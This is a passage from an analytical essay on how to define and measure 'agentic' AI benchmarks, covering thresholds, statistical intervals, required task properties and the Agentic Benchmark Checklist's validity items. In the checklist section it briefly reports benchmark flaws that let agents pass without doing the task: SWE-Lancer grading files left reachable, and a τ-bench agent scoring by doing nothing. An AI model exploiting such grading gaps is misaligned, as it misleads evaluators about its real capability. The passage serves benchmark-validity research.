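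A comparison between two interactive conditions does not measure the advantage of interaction. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) reports "significant performance drops" when agents go from working without a user to guiding a simulated customer who can also take actions. The agent interacts with its environment in both conditions, so neither score can serve as b. Adding the customer makes the task harder and lowers the agent's score, but it could still raise the relative advantage. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 alone and an open-loop plan scores 0.4, for a relative advantage of 0.5. If the customer's unpredictable replies reduce the agent's score to 0.5 and the plan's to 0.05, the relative advantage rises to 0.9.

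## Choosing the threshold

Classifying a task as agentic requires choosing a threshold δ as well as measuring the relative advantage. Kim and colleagues call δ "task-dependent" but give no rule for setting it, so whoever chooses δ can decide whether the task counts as agentic.

### A threshold for every verdict

Suppose experiments measure a relative advantage of 0.05 on some task. The task is agentic if δ is 0.04 and non-agentic if δ is 0.06, and a task-dependent threshold permits either choice. More generally, a task with any positive advantage v is agentic if δ is v/2 and non-agentic if δ is v, since the advantage must be strictly greater than δ. If anyone may choose δ this way, "agentic" means only that v is above zero. Someone who already believes that web research is agentic can pick a δ that classifies it as agentic, which makes the definition circular.

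A threshold can vary from case to case without being circular if a rule fixes it in advance. Medical researchers do this in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. The largest acceptable loss, called the margin, differs between diseases. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy (PERT)* describes a method that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends. Researchers take earlier trials of the standard treatment against a placebo and find the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its benefit. They then set the margin so that the new treatment keeps a meaningful part of that lower figure, typically at least half. If the interval ran from 20 to 40 percentage points, the margin would be at most 10 points. Two teams using the same earlier trials and the same fraction would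 get the same margin before either had tested the new treatment.

Trial researchers don't always follow such a rule. According to *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a systematic review, researchers specified a margin in about 95% of the trials published in 2014 and 2019, but explained its size in only 36.7% of the 2014 trials and 56.8% of the 2019 trials. Readers can still dispute an unexplained number, but Kim and colleagues give no number for δ.

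They do give a threshold for a different decision, whether to add more agents. They calculate from their statistical model that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. That figure is rough because one of the two coefficients used to calculate it is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but other researchers can test it on new benchmarks.

Choosing δ after seeing the results would be worse than choosing it arbitrarily beforehand. *Reporting Recommendations for Tumor Marker Prognostic Studies (REMARK)*, a guide to research on measurements that predict how a cancer will progress, warns that cut-offs chosen to give the most impressive result greatly exaggerate the effect and often produce false positives. A benchmark designer who measured ten tasks and then set δ just below the lowest-scoring task they wanted to keep would make a similar mistake.

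### What the division does

Even a δ fixed in advance can classify tasks oddly, because the formula divides by the interactive score. The table uses a hard task and an easy one to show how much the classification depends on how one expresses the gain.

| | Hard task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|
| Best interactive score | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Best single-shot score | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Absolute gain | 0.01 | 0.20 |
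| Relative advantage | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Share of single-shot failures that interaction removes | 0.01 | 0.80 |

In 1,000 attempts, interaction adds 10 successes on the hard task and 200 on the easy one, but only the hard task is agentic when δ is 0.3. Dividing the gain by the room for improvement, as in the last row, would rank the easy task higher.

Dividing the gain by the agent's score allows very hard benchmarks to qualify. If the best agent scores 0.02, the absolute gain cannot exceed 0.02, so any sizable absolute threshold would exclude the benchmark. And half of the agent's successes on the hard task do depend on interaction. But a relative threshold is biased against tasks that single answers often solve. With δ at 0.3, a task on which single answers succeed 75% of the time can never count as agentic, because even a perfect agent would have a relative advantage of only 0.25.

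Trial researchers face the same choice and haven't settled it. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* explains that for yes-or-no outcomes, the margin can be a difference between two risks or a ratio of them, and that the FDA's approach most often uses the difference. *Interpretation of active-control randomised trials* calls the standard scale for time-to-event outcomes "arbitrary". Benchmarks could require both a minimum relative advantage and a minimum absolute gain of, say, five points, which would at least exclude the hard task in the table.

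Whether a task passes the threshold also depends on how easy the answer is to guess. With δ at 0.6, the two-box game fails with a relative advantage of 0.5, while the four-box game passes with 0.75. The games differ only in the number of boxes, so a designer could make a task count as agentic just by adding wrong options.

Correcting the scores for guessing removes this difference. If c is the chance of guessing right, the corrected score is (score − c)/(1 − c), which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for perfect play. Single answers then score 0 in both games, agents score 1, and the relative advantage is 1 for any number of boxes. The correction suits multiple-choice tasks, but the chance of guessing a working software patch is tiny and its exact value is unknown.

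### A few tasks can carry a benchmark

Kim and colleagues average the scores over task instances before comparing them, so one number stands for the whole benchmark. For example, a benchmark might have 100 office tasks. Twenty require a detail that appears only in a customer's record, and on these an agent succeeds 90% of the time, while a system that gives a single answer never does. The other 80 are difficult calculations with all the figures in the description, and both systems get 30% of them right.

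interactive score = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

single-shot score = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

relative advantage = (0.42 − 0.24)/0.42 ≈ 0.43

With δ at 0.4, the benchmark is agentic, although interaction adds nothing on four-fifths of its tasks. The average of the 100 separate relative advantages is only 0.2. The two figures differ because the formula weights each task by its interactive score:

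$$\frac{A-B}{A} = \sum_i \frac{A_i}{\sum_j A_j} \times \frac{A_i - B_i}{A_i}$$

Here A_i and B_i are the best scores on task i. The record look-ups make up 20% of the tasks but get 43% of the weight, because agents do well on them. If both systems later learned to do 90% of the calculations correctly, the benchmark would lose the label because its relative advantage would fall to 0.2, even though nothing about the look-ups had changed.

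Reporting results task by task would show twenty tasks with an advantage of 1 and eighty with an advantage of 0. The designer could then publish two benchmarks, and a researcher studying interaction could run only the twenty relevant tasks. Task-level results would also reveal gains and losses that can cancel out in an average and leave it near zero, as if interaction made no difference. In *Proof of Time*, for example, agents beat single answers on some judgements and did worse on others, and some agent runs ended because they had used up their message allowance.

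Each task's advantage is hard to estimate from a single attempt because results vary between attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems in an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. The result therefore depends on the attempt for more than a third of the problems, and an experimenter would need many repetitions to estimate each task's advantage. Reporting by type of task, such as look-ups and calculations, is a compromise that requires fewer runs.

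### When the interval contains the threshold

Measured scores are uncertain, unlike the exact scores in these examples. Kim and colleagues used only 20 problems each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench because of the computation required. They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, drawing 10,000 new sets of 20 from the observed results and recording how much the score varied. The 95% intervals were typically about ±20 percentage points for each combination of model and design, and Kim and colleagues describe comparisons between individual pairs as "underpowered".

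Take δ = 0.4 and the study's single agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 14 of the 20 SWE-bench problems. The study has no single-shot score, so suppose the same model solves 7 of the 20 in one reply. The estimated relative advantage is 1 − 7/14 = 0.5, and the benchmark seems to pass. If a and b are the two measured scores and n is 20, the usual approximation for the standard error of the logarithm of b/a is

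$$\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{na} + \frac{1-b}{nb}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3}{14} + \frac{0.65}{7}} \approx 0.34$$

The 95% interval for b/a then runs from 0.26 to 0.97, so the interval for the relative advantage runs from 0.03 to 0.74. Interaction might account for anywhere from almost none to nearly three-quarters of the agent's successes.

This calculation treats the two sets of results as unrelated, which discards information when both systems attempt the same problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing results question by question. Suppose the agent's 14 successes include all seven problems that the single reply solved. The only uncertainty is then the share of the agent's successes that a single reply can match, which is 7 out of 14 in this sample. A Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, puts that share between 0.27 and 0.73, and the relative advantage has the same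 range. This is much narrower than 0.03 to 0.74, but it still includes 0.4.

The closer a task's measured advantage is to the threshold, the more problems it takes to label the task reliably. With the same pattern of results, distinguishing an advantage of 0.5 from a threshold of 0.4 would take about 140 problems. An advantage of 0.45 would take about 540, which is more than SWE-bench Verified contains.

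Bootstrap intervals also tend to be too narrow for samples this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found this in simulations where they knew the true score, and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano solved 1 of the 20 SWE-bench problems as a single agent. Kim and colleagues' bootstrap interval for this result is 0% to 15%, while the Wilson interval is about 1% to 24%. The error would be worse for a single-reply system that failed all 20 problems. Every bootstrap sample would score 0%, so the relative advantage would seem to be exactly 1. The Wilson interval for the same result reaches 16%, so the relative advantage of an agent that scores 30% could be as low as 0.46.

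An agent's score varies from run to run even when all 500 problems are used. Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the lowest and highest scores of identical runs. One agent's ten scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. If a single reply reliably scored 15%, the relative advantage would be 0.30 in the agent's worst run and 0.43 in its best, so with δ at 0.4, whether the benchmark counted as agentic would depend on the run. Bjarnason and colleagues advise averaging several runs and calculating beforehand how many runs a comparison needs.

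*A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* describes a trial result as potentially indeterminate when the 95% interval includes the margin. Benchmark developers could likewise call a task agentic if the whole interval is above δ, non-agentic if it is all below δ, and undecided otherwise. In the example with 20 problems, the benchmark would be undecided.

### Four ways to repair the definition

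The simplest repair is to use one fixed δ for all tasks. This removes the circularity, and the number could be set by convention, like the convention in drug trials of keeping 50% of the benefit. With δ at 0.5, a task would be agentic if a single answer achieves less than half of what interaction achieves. But a fixed δ doesn't address guessing, mixed benchmarks or the bias towards hard tasks, and there is no argument for choosing 0.5 over 0.4. That choice could determine whether SWE-bench Verified counts as agentic, since the experiments with whole projects in the prompt imply that its relative advantage is at most about 0.49.

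A δ tied to the cost of interaction would have a reason behind it. Let V be the value of a solved task and c the extra cost of an interactive attempt. Interaction pays when V × (A − B) is greater than c. Dividing both sides by V × A turns this into the inequality of Kim and colleagues, with

$$\delta = \frac{c}{V A}$$

If a working repair is worth $10, an agent costs $2 more than a single reply, and the best agent succeeds 80% of the time, δ is 0.25. This threshold varies by task without being circular, because the cost and the value don't depend on the single-shot score. It also rules out tiny gains on hard tasks. If the best agent succeeded 2% of the time at the same prices, δ would be 10, which no task can reach.

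The necessary costs are measurable. *AgentCompass* (2026) reports that agents take about four steps on a scientific programming benchmark and often tens of steps on software engineering. Kim and colleagues estimate that teamwork costs roughly $0.008 per 1% gain in success for hybrid teams of OpenAI models and $0.024 for those of Anthropic models. If the costs of interaction differed as much, δ for the same task would be three times as high for Anthropic's customers as for OpenAI's. δ could even be negative, because an agent sometimes costs less than a single reply to a very long prompt. A cost-based threshold is therefore a poor way to classify tasks, though it is a good guide for a buyer.

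A third option is to drop δ and test whether the advantage exceeds zero, but this measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the gain. Suppose an agent solves five problems that the single reply fails, and fails none that the single reply solves. If neither system were better, the chance of all five differences favouring the agent would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, so the task passes at the usual 5% level. It passes whether the benchmark has 20 problems, where the gain is 25 percentage points, or 500, where it is one point. With enough problems, almost every task would pass, which would make the word "substantially" in Kim and colleagues' description meaningless.

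A gap above zero can still be useful as a rough filter. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) wanted tasks on which AI agents benefit from remembering what they have seen. They compared agents that received more or less information about the current state. In Battleship, for example, one player sees every earlier hit and miss, while another sees only whether the last shot hit. Tao and colleagues ask for a "large gap" between the two kinds of agent but, like Kim and colleagues, set no number. The comparison still excluded some plausible candidates. On most of a popular set of simulated robot tasks with hidden positions or speeds, agents with all the information did worse than agents that lacked some of it but had a memory. Tao and colleagues concluded that something other than missing information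 was holding the agents back, and kept only two of these tasks.

The last option is to report the advantage as a number, without a cut-off. Theorists who study the adaptivity gap have always done this. For agents that write research reports, *IDRBench* (2026) similarly reports the change in quality when an agent may ask the user questions, along with the extra turns and tokens. A cut-off of 0.4 would give opposite labels to benchmarks at 0.39 and 0.41, and the same label to benchmarks at 0.41 and 0.95. *Reporting Recommendations for Tumor Marker Prognostic Studies (REMARK)* strongly discourages splitting a measurement into two categories for analysis, because this discards information. Benchmark developers would do better to publish both scores, the absolute and relative gains, an interval and the budgets.

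### Selecting benchmarks still takes a yes or a no

The best argument for a cut-off is that some decisions have only two outcomes. The same guide accepts cut-offs for decisions, provided that researchers analyse the full measurement first. Kim and colleagues had to decide whether or not to run each benchmark. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* similarly used a cut-off to assemble a small set of difficult tasks from a pool of 6,627. It kept those on which leading agents had succeeded in at most 33% of 18 trials, which left 1,311 for closer inspection. The 33% cut-off is arbitrary, and a task with a true success rate of 40% would have at least a one-in-five chance of getting through. But anyone can repeat the selection or see how a different cut-off would change it.

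A published cut-off also guards against choosing benchmarks to suit a conclusion. Across the six benchmarks in Kim and colleagues' study, teams of agents did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. Teams did worst on PlanCraft, the benchmark on which a single reply seems most likely to do well. If PlanCraft had failed the test for agentic tasks and been excluded, teams would have done roughly 10% better on average across the other five. Whether teams appear to help therefore depends on whether PlanCraft is included, and the paper gives no measured criterion for that choice.

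So a cut-off, δ, is still useful, but it should be chosen to suit each study rather than built into the definition of "agentic". The relative advantage is a property of the task, for a stated class of single answers and a stated date. Researchers comparing teams of agents might announce beforehand that they will include a benchmark only if the whole interval for its relative advantage is above 0.3, and that they will add problems to any undecided benchmark until their budget runs out. Another group could set δ at 0.6, and the two would still agree about the measurements.

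## Three properties required of an agentic benchmark

Without a threshold or single-shot scores, nobody can apply the inequality to the six benchmarks in the study. But Kim and colleagues also list three properties that they call necessary for an agentic benchmark, and a reader can look for these in a task description without running any model:

- Sequential interdependence: what the agent does later depends on what it has already observed, and "a one-shot policy cannot achieve high reward".
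- Partial observability: critical information about the state of the environment is hidden, and the agent has to get it by asking questions or using tools.
- Adaptive strategy formation: the policy must "update internal beliefs" as interaction brings new evidence.

A typical software repair has all three properties. The agent opens a file because a search listed it, can't see the faulty line until it opens the file, and may conclude from a failed test that the fault is somewhere else. Simpler tasks often have only one of the properties, or have a large advantage of interaction without all three.

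### What counts as a high reward

Sequential interdependence combines two claims. One is that a one-shot policy can't achieve high reward. This claim is about B, the best single-shot score, which is already in the inequality. The two conditions are not quite the same, because the claim sets an absolute limit on B, while the inequality compares B with A, the best interactive score.

If "high" means 0.5 or more, a task with A = 0.95 and B = 0.6 lacks the property, although its relative advantage is 0.37. With the same threshold, a task with A = 0.10 and B = 0.09 meets this half of the property, although its relative advantage is only 0.1. The two conditions agree only if "high" means at least (1 − δ) × A, which makes the claim the same as the inequality. Kim and colleagues give no value for "high" or for δ.

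Requiring later actions to depend on earlier observations adds to the inequality by giving a reason for the low single-shot score. A weak solver that has to answer a long cup puzzle immediately will also score low, but the description already contains everything it could observe. The puzzle therefore fails this requirement, even though it satisfies the inequality if g is a single forward pass.

An experimenter can test for dependence by changing one hidden fact and checking whether a good agent's later actions change. If someone moves the prize from box 2 to box 3, the agent names a different box. The cup puzzle has no hidden fact to change. This test doesn't require a single-shot system, but it doesn't measure the size of the gain. In the game where the prize is in box 1 with 95% probability, a careful agent also changes its answer when the prize moves, but its relative advantage is only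 0.05.

The paper's introduction gives a weaker version of the property, "sustained multi-step interactions" with an environment. An agent that opens fifty files in an order fixed by the prompt meets this condition even if nothing it reads affects what it does next.

### Hidden facts and visible events

A task can have a large relative advantage without partial observability. An agent that must match three coin flips, and sees each one before choosing, has a relative advantage of 7/8 although nothing about the current state is hidden. A similar office task would be watching a complete display of a company's servers and restarting whichever one fails. A benchmark of such tasks could satisfy the inequality while lacking partial observability, which Kim and colleagues call necessary.

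They could reply that future flips are hidden information. This stretches the word "state", but it is not unreasonable, since a simulator may already have stored the number that will determine the next flip. The definition also says that the agent must acquire the information actively, and a coin lands whether or not anyone asks. Their formal description of an agent has an answer to this as well. Every action in it is a tool call, and every observation is the environment's response to one:

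$$o_t = E(\alpha_t)$$

Here α is the action, E is the environment, and o is the observation. In this set-up, an agent must call a tool to see even a coin on a table, so the coin game passes.

The reply works, but it makes partial observability much broader. The property now holds for any task in which an observation provides something the agent couldn't have known at the start, so it no longer distinguishes searching for an existing fact from reacting to a new event.

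PlanCraft, the Minecraft benchmark, has the opposite problem. Every agent can see the inventory but looks up recipes, which are rules of the game and the same in every attempt. If recipes count as hidden information, the benchmark has the property only for models that haven't memorised them, which would fit the paper's remark that "agentic" is relative to current models. If recipes don't count, PlanCraft seems to lack a necessary property, even though it is one of the study's six benchmarks.

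### Beliefs belong to the agent

Adaptive strategy formation is a requirement on the agent's policy, so it is odd to list it as a property of a benchmark. On the same software repair task, one agent may revise its theory of the fault while another resubmits the same patch until its budget runs out. An evaluator also can't observe an agent's beliefs directly, and the models' weights stay fixed throughout the study.

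The property makes more sense as a claim about success, namely that no policy can do well on the task unless it responds to evidence. Suppose a fault is in file A with probability 0.7 and in file B with probability 0.3. An agent may run one test before choosing which file to repair. The test fails 90% of the time if the fault is in A and 20% of the time if it is in B. If the test passes, the probability that the fault is in A falls to

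$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.23$$

so the agent should switch to B. An agent that follows the test chooses correctly 87% of the time, compared with 70% for one that always chooses A. The relative advantage is about 0.20, and no agent can get it while ignoring the test.

This version is a property of the task, but it no longer mentions beliefs. A fixed rule, "repair A if the test fails and B if it passes", also reaches 87% without calculating any probability, so the score doesn't show whether an agent reasoned about the evidence. The task requires only that the best action change with the observation, which is already the useful half of sequential interdependence.

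Elsewhere, Kim and colleagues come closer to a task property when they say that some static benchmarks "require identical solution strategies". By that description, the box game would be static, because the same strategy of opening boxes until the prize appears solves every instance, even though the relative advantage with a hundred boxes is 0.99.

The study does try to measure changes in certainty, but between agents. The researchers sampled ten lines of reasoning before a team's agents coordinated and ten afterwards, and estimated the chance of success, p, each time. They defined the information gain as

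$$\Delta I = \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{p_{\text{before}}(1 - p_{\text{before}})}{p_{\text{after}}(1 - p_{\text{after}})}$$

A rise in p from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a gain of about 0.74 bits. The formula counts increased certainty as a gain, and p = 0.5 is the least certain value, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 gives −0.74 bits even though the agents have presumably learned something useful. On the finance questions, the gain averaged 1.4 bits in successful trials and 0.4 in failed ones. This is some evidence that useful messages are associated with success in teams, but it doesn't show whether a task forces a lone agent to revise its view of the environment.

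### Using the properties as a filter

Once their overlaps are removed, the three properties require that something is unknown at the start, that learning it changes the best action, and that the resulting gain is large. The first two are yes-or-no conditions, and the third is a quantity. The table applies them to some small tasks, assuming the agent can reason for as long as it needs before giving a single answer.

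| Task | Something unknown at the start | Learning it changes the best action | Relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match three coin flips | Yes | Yes | 0.88 |
| Find a prize in one of four boxes | Yes | Yes | 0.75 |
| Find a fault in one of two files, with one test | Yes | Yes | 0.20 |
| Find a prize that is in box 1 with 95% probability | Yes | Yes | 0.05 |
| Find a prize that is always in box 3, with the boxes' colours hidden | Yes | No | 0 |
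| Follow a long list of cup swaps | No | No | 0 |

Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee a substantial advantage, since the four tasks that meet both have advantages ranging from 0.05 to 0.88. The conditions are still an easy way to rule tasks out. A designer who can't name any hidden fact or chance event that would change the agent's actions has little reason to run a comparison with single answers, unless the tools do calculations that the model can't do itself.

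Kim and colleagues do not report such a check for each of their six benchmarks. Their summary table lists each benchmark's subject and kind of task, but not which facts are hidden or which actions depend on them.

### Three steps and a score of zero

The study's own material raises doubts about two of the six benchmarks. One is PlanCraft, where the three-turn diorite attempt seems to break the rule that every benchmark "enforces" trajectories of more than three steps.

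The attempt might satisfy the rule if steps are counted differently. The recipe needs six pieces of diorite, and the attempt has eight steps if each move counts as one. The rule might also apply to averages, since single agents took 7.2 turns on average across the study. Under either reading, it is still unclear how a benchmark could enforce a minimum length without penalising an agent for finding a shorter solution.

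A minimum length would also exclude short tasks in which interaction gives a large advantage, such as reading a booking reference in a customer's record and then cancelling the booking.

The other doubt concerns WorkBench, the set of office tasks. Kim and colleagues give each benchmark a "domain complexity" score between 0 and 1, based on sequential interdependence, how much the state changes during the task, and how much worse teams do than single agents. WorkBench scores 0.000, and the accompanying description begins "Minimal sequential constraints". A benchmark with no sequential interdependence would fail the first of the three required properties.

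There may be no real contradiction, because the term has a different meaning in the complexity score. There it refers to steps that must come in a strict order, so tasks that split into parallel parts score low. For example, an agent might look up five customers' addresses in any order and then send five e-mails. The task has few constraints on order, but every e-mail depends on something the agent has read. PlanCraft is roughly the reverse, with a strict order of moves and little hidden information. The zero could also be relative, because the researchers normalised each component, which may have automatically given the lowest of the six benchmarks a 0. They publish neither the component values nor the formula, so a reader can't tell whether WorkBench has little interdependence or just less than the others.

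The complexity score is poor evidence because the researchers partly calibrated it on the team results they use it to explain. Even so, it doesn't fit those results well. The researchers say that teams help below a score of about 0.40 and do harm above it. The table compares the best team design on each benchmark with a single agent.

| Benchmark | Complexity score | Best team against one agent | Fits the 0.40 rule |
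|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | 0.000 | +5.6% | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.255 | −2.1% | No |
| Finance-Agent | 0.407 | +80.8% | No |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.414 | +1.7% | No |
| PlanCraft | 0.419 | −39.1% | Yes |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.839 | +9.2% | No |

Finance-Agent and PlanCraft have nearly the same complexity score, but their results differ the most. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that complexity alone does not predict how well teams will do, and they give more weight to whether a task splits into independent parts.

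WorkBench would be easy to test directly because, according to the paper, its grader compares the agent's function calls with an expected sequence. An experimenter could ask a model to write the whole sequence in one reply and grade it the same way. The model would often succeed on requests that contain every necessary detail and mostly fail on those that depend on a look-up. Its overall success rate would estimate the missing B.

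### Who proposed the properties?

Kim and colleagues define agentic tasks "following" the Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues, and elsewhere say that they are extending or building on it. A reader would probably conclude that the checklist contains the three properties, or at least an earlier version of them.

Zhu and colleagues list no such properties in their main text, their account of how they chose benchmarks, or their table of sources for the individual checks. They examine whether a task tests the intended ability and whether the grader recognises success. The abstract of the final conference version, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), describes the same subject, as do the slides for Zhu's talk of the same title.

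"Extending" is therefore a fair description but "following" is misleading, because the checklist paper by Zhu and colleagues is about when a benchmark's results are valid, and Kim and colleagues add conditions for when a benchmark is agentic. Kim and colleagues also cite the checklist paper as one of two sources for their formal description of an agent system as a set of agents with a shared environment, a pattern of communication and a rule for coordinating them. This citation is misleading too, because the main text of the checklist paper contains nothing like that description.

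Kim and colleagues should get credit for this list of three properties, although they write that formalising them is not their contribution. The ideas are older, as researchers in automated planning were already distinguishing in the 1990s between plans that react to observations and plans that don't.

### Seventy-eight benchmarks sorted

Zhu and colleagues give their own criterion for "agentic" in an appendix. They collected 78 benchmarks, combining those that eight AI companies had used to present models released between January 2024 and March 2025 with those that had won awards at academic conferences. They called a benchmark agentic if its tasks require "multistep reasoning or command execution". That ruled out tests of factual recall, ordinary question-and-answer sets and what they considered straightforward programming tasks.

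The "or" in this criterion makes it much broader than Kim and colleagues' definition. A hard mathematics problem qualifies because it takes many reasoning steps, even if the solver never receives an observation.

| Benchmark | What the system does | Zhu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs a fault in a software project | Agentic | Agentic |
| HumanEval | Writes a short function from a full description | Non-agentic | Non-agentic |
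| MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions | Non-agentic | Non-agentic |
| Codeforces | Writes a program for a contest problem | Agentic | Not classified |
| FrontierMath | Solves a very hard mathematics problem | Agentic | Not classified |

The two groups agree on the clear cases but would probably disagree on FrontierMath. Kim and colleagues class school mathematics as non-agentic because each problem contains everything needed to solve it, and the same is true of FrontierMath's harder problems. Running programs could still help with heavy calculations, so the relative advantage for a particular model might not be zero.

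Whether Codeforces is an agentic benchmark depends on how the evaluator runs it. Kim and colleagues call HumanEval non-agentic because each problem description specifies the whole task, and this is also true of contest problems. But human contestants on the Codeforces website learn whether a submission passed the hidden tests, and may submit again if it failed. A benchmark based on these problems measures interaction to some extent if it gives the model the same feedback, but not if it grades a single program.

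A criterion based on multistep reasoning is also hard to apply consistently. Zhu and colleagues mark "Math" as non-agentic but MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, as agentic. They also mark problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, as non-agentic but those from CNMO, a Chinese one, as agentic. They report 25 agentic benchmarks in the text but mark only about 20 as agentic in the table. Their final list has 17 and leaves out four mathematics benchmarks marked as agentic in the table, including MATH-500.

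These inconsistencies barely weaken the checklist, because Zhu and colleagues wanted benchmarks whose results are difficult to grade. Free-form answers, programs and changed files all make grading harder, whether or not the system interacted with anything. They examined ten of the 17 benchmarks in depth, and most of these, such as WebArena and OSWorld, clearly involve an environment.

Two of the ten benchmarks, BIRD and KernelBench, might not count as agentic under the inequality. In BIRD, the model writes a database query, and in KernelBench, it writes a fast program to run on a graphics chip. If the prompt fully describes the database or the required calculation, a model could do well with a single reply. In the InterCode experiments on similar database questions, supplying the table names removed most of GPT-3.5's relative advantage from interaction. The faults that Zhu and colleagues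 found in these two benchmarks are real either way, but they are evidence about grading programs in general, not specifically about grading interaction.

### Agentic as a matter of degree

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) treat "agentic" as a matter of degree rather than a category. They consider a system more agentic if it works in a more complex environment, pursues goals with less supervision, or uses tools and planning. Kapoor also worked on the checklist, so both usages exist within one research group.

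A scale of this kind describes the system, while the relative advantage describes the task. For example, an agent with a web browser and a planning module is highly agentic even when it answers a question about the Earth's atmosphere, which doesn't require such a system. Conversely, a short program that opens boxes in order is barely agentic by Kapoor and colleagues' definition, but it gets the full benefit of interaction in the box game.

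Some researchers call even multiple-choice tests agentic, as with the benchmark AgentVQA. With four options, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, so the relative advantage of interaction can't exceed 0.75, however much the system has to look up.

Xuan and colleagues require that a system's actions change what it faces later, so they would reject many such tests. They would also reject FrontierMath, even with a calculator or a programming tool, because they do not count long reasoning or a hidden calculation as interaction. Harbor's scheme classifies benchmarks mainly by their designers' intentions. Under this scheme, HumanEval is non-agentic as published but could become "modified-agentic" if access to files and repeated runs changed the results.

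These differences could affect the answer to Kim and colleagues' question of whether teams of agents beat single agents. A researcher might test this on the benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues list as agentic, which include contest programming and mathematics. On those tasks, several copies of a model can work on the same unchanging problem and compare answers, so teams would probably look better than on tasks chosen for their advantage of interaction. Researchers using either sample could say that they had tested agentic tasks.

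## The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

However researchers define "agentic", they can compare interactive systems with single answers only if the scores are right. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 43 items for judging whether they are. Zhu and colleagues base it on two equivalences:

$$\text{target capability} \iff \text{task success} \iff \text{positive score}$$

Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability that the designers want to test. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. When both hold, a positive score shows that the agent has the capability. Each condition can fail in either direction of its "if and only if".

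| Broken link | What happens | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and success | An agent without the capability succeeds | False pass | KernelBench left reference results within reach of the program under test |
| Capability and success | A capable agent can't succeed | False failure | A website in WebArena limited how often agents could use it |
| Success and score | The scorer accepts an unsolved task | False pass | A software test in SWE-bench Verified missed an important case |
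| Success and score | The scorer rejects a solved task | False failure | BIRD's reference answer allowed only one of two reasonable readings of a question |

Task validity and outcome validity are hard to tell apart. In OSWorld, a set of tasks on a desktop computer, some correct work failed because the scorer depended on websites that had since changed. By the definitions, rejecting a solved task is a fault in outcome validity, but Zhu and colleagues classify this case under task validity. Their main example of broken task validity is an agent that passes part of τ-bench by doing nothing, yet in their detailed assessment they list this fault under outcome validity and give τ-bench full marks for task validity. The score is wrong in either case, so the confusion mostly affects how many faults of each kind they count.

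"If and only if" is also an ideal. An agent's results vary between attempts, so it doesn't simply have or lack the capability. Developers can make false passes and false failures rarer, but they can't eliminate them.

### Sources of the items

Zhu and colleagues developed the checklist starting from 17 benchmarks, which they had narrowed down from 78. They also used published reports of faults, existing frameworks for testing agents, established practice in fields such as software testing, and their own experience building benchmarks.

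Many items on the checklist address known problems. For example, one item requires developers to tell agents which answer format to use, because an earlier study found that answer-reading programs with unstated assumptions about format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. Another item, on measuring the quality of software tests, draws on a 1997 survey of testing methods. The checklist is therefore probably strongest on faults that were already known by early 2025.

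### Task validity: tools, environment and implementation

Ten items cover task validity. The table shortens their wording from *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, by the Kang Lab at the University of Illinois. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks, and the last column shows how many did not meet each item.

| Item | Requirement | Missed by |
|---|---|---|
| T.1 | Developers specify the versions of all tools | 3 |
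| T.2 | Online services that agents need stay available | 2 |
| T.3 | The evaluation stops or handles the error if a service fails | 2 |
| T.4 | Nothing remains from earlier runs | 1 |
| T.5 | The agent has no access to reference answers or other grading material | 2 |
| T.6 | The set-up does not change over time | 1 |
| T.7 | Developers have verified the reference answers | 2 |
| T.8 | Developers have verified that each task is solvable | 2 |
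| T.9 | An automatic solver can complete every task | 4 |
| T.10 | No flaw in the software lets an agent pass without doing the task | 2 |

A breach of T.5 can invalidate a benchmark's scores. SWE-Lancer, which consists of real freelance programming jobs, gave agents access to the files used for grading. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% without completing a single job.

T.6 guards against faults that appear after release. Some OSWorld tasks use live websites, and by the time of the assessment, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section, so agents' scores in that section were too low.

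T.7 and T.8 concern mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks. One BIRD question asks for the name, independence year and surface area of the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, a sensible database query could return all of them or just one. The scorer compares the result with that of a reference query, so it can fail an agent that read the question reasonably.

An automatic solver (T.9) shows that each task is possible and that the scorer accepts at least one correct solution. In SWE-bench Verified, the original programmers' patches serve this purpose. But a solver doesn't show that the scorer accepts other correct solutions or rejects wrong ones. For T.10, Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for odd results in pilot runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

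### Outcome validity: one set of items per scoring method

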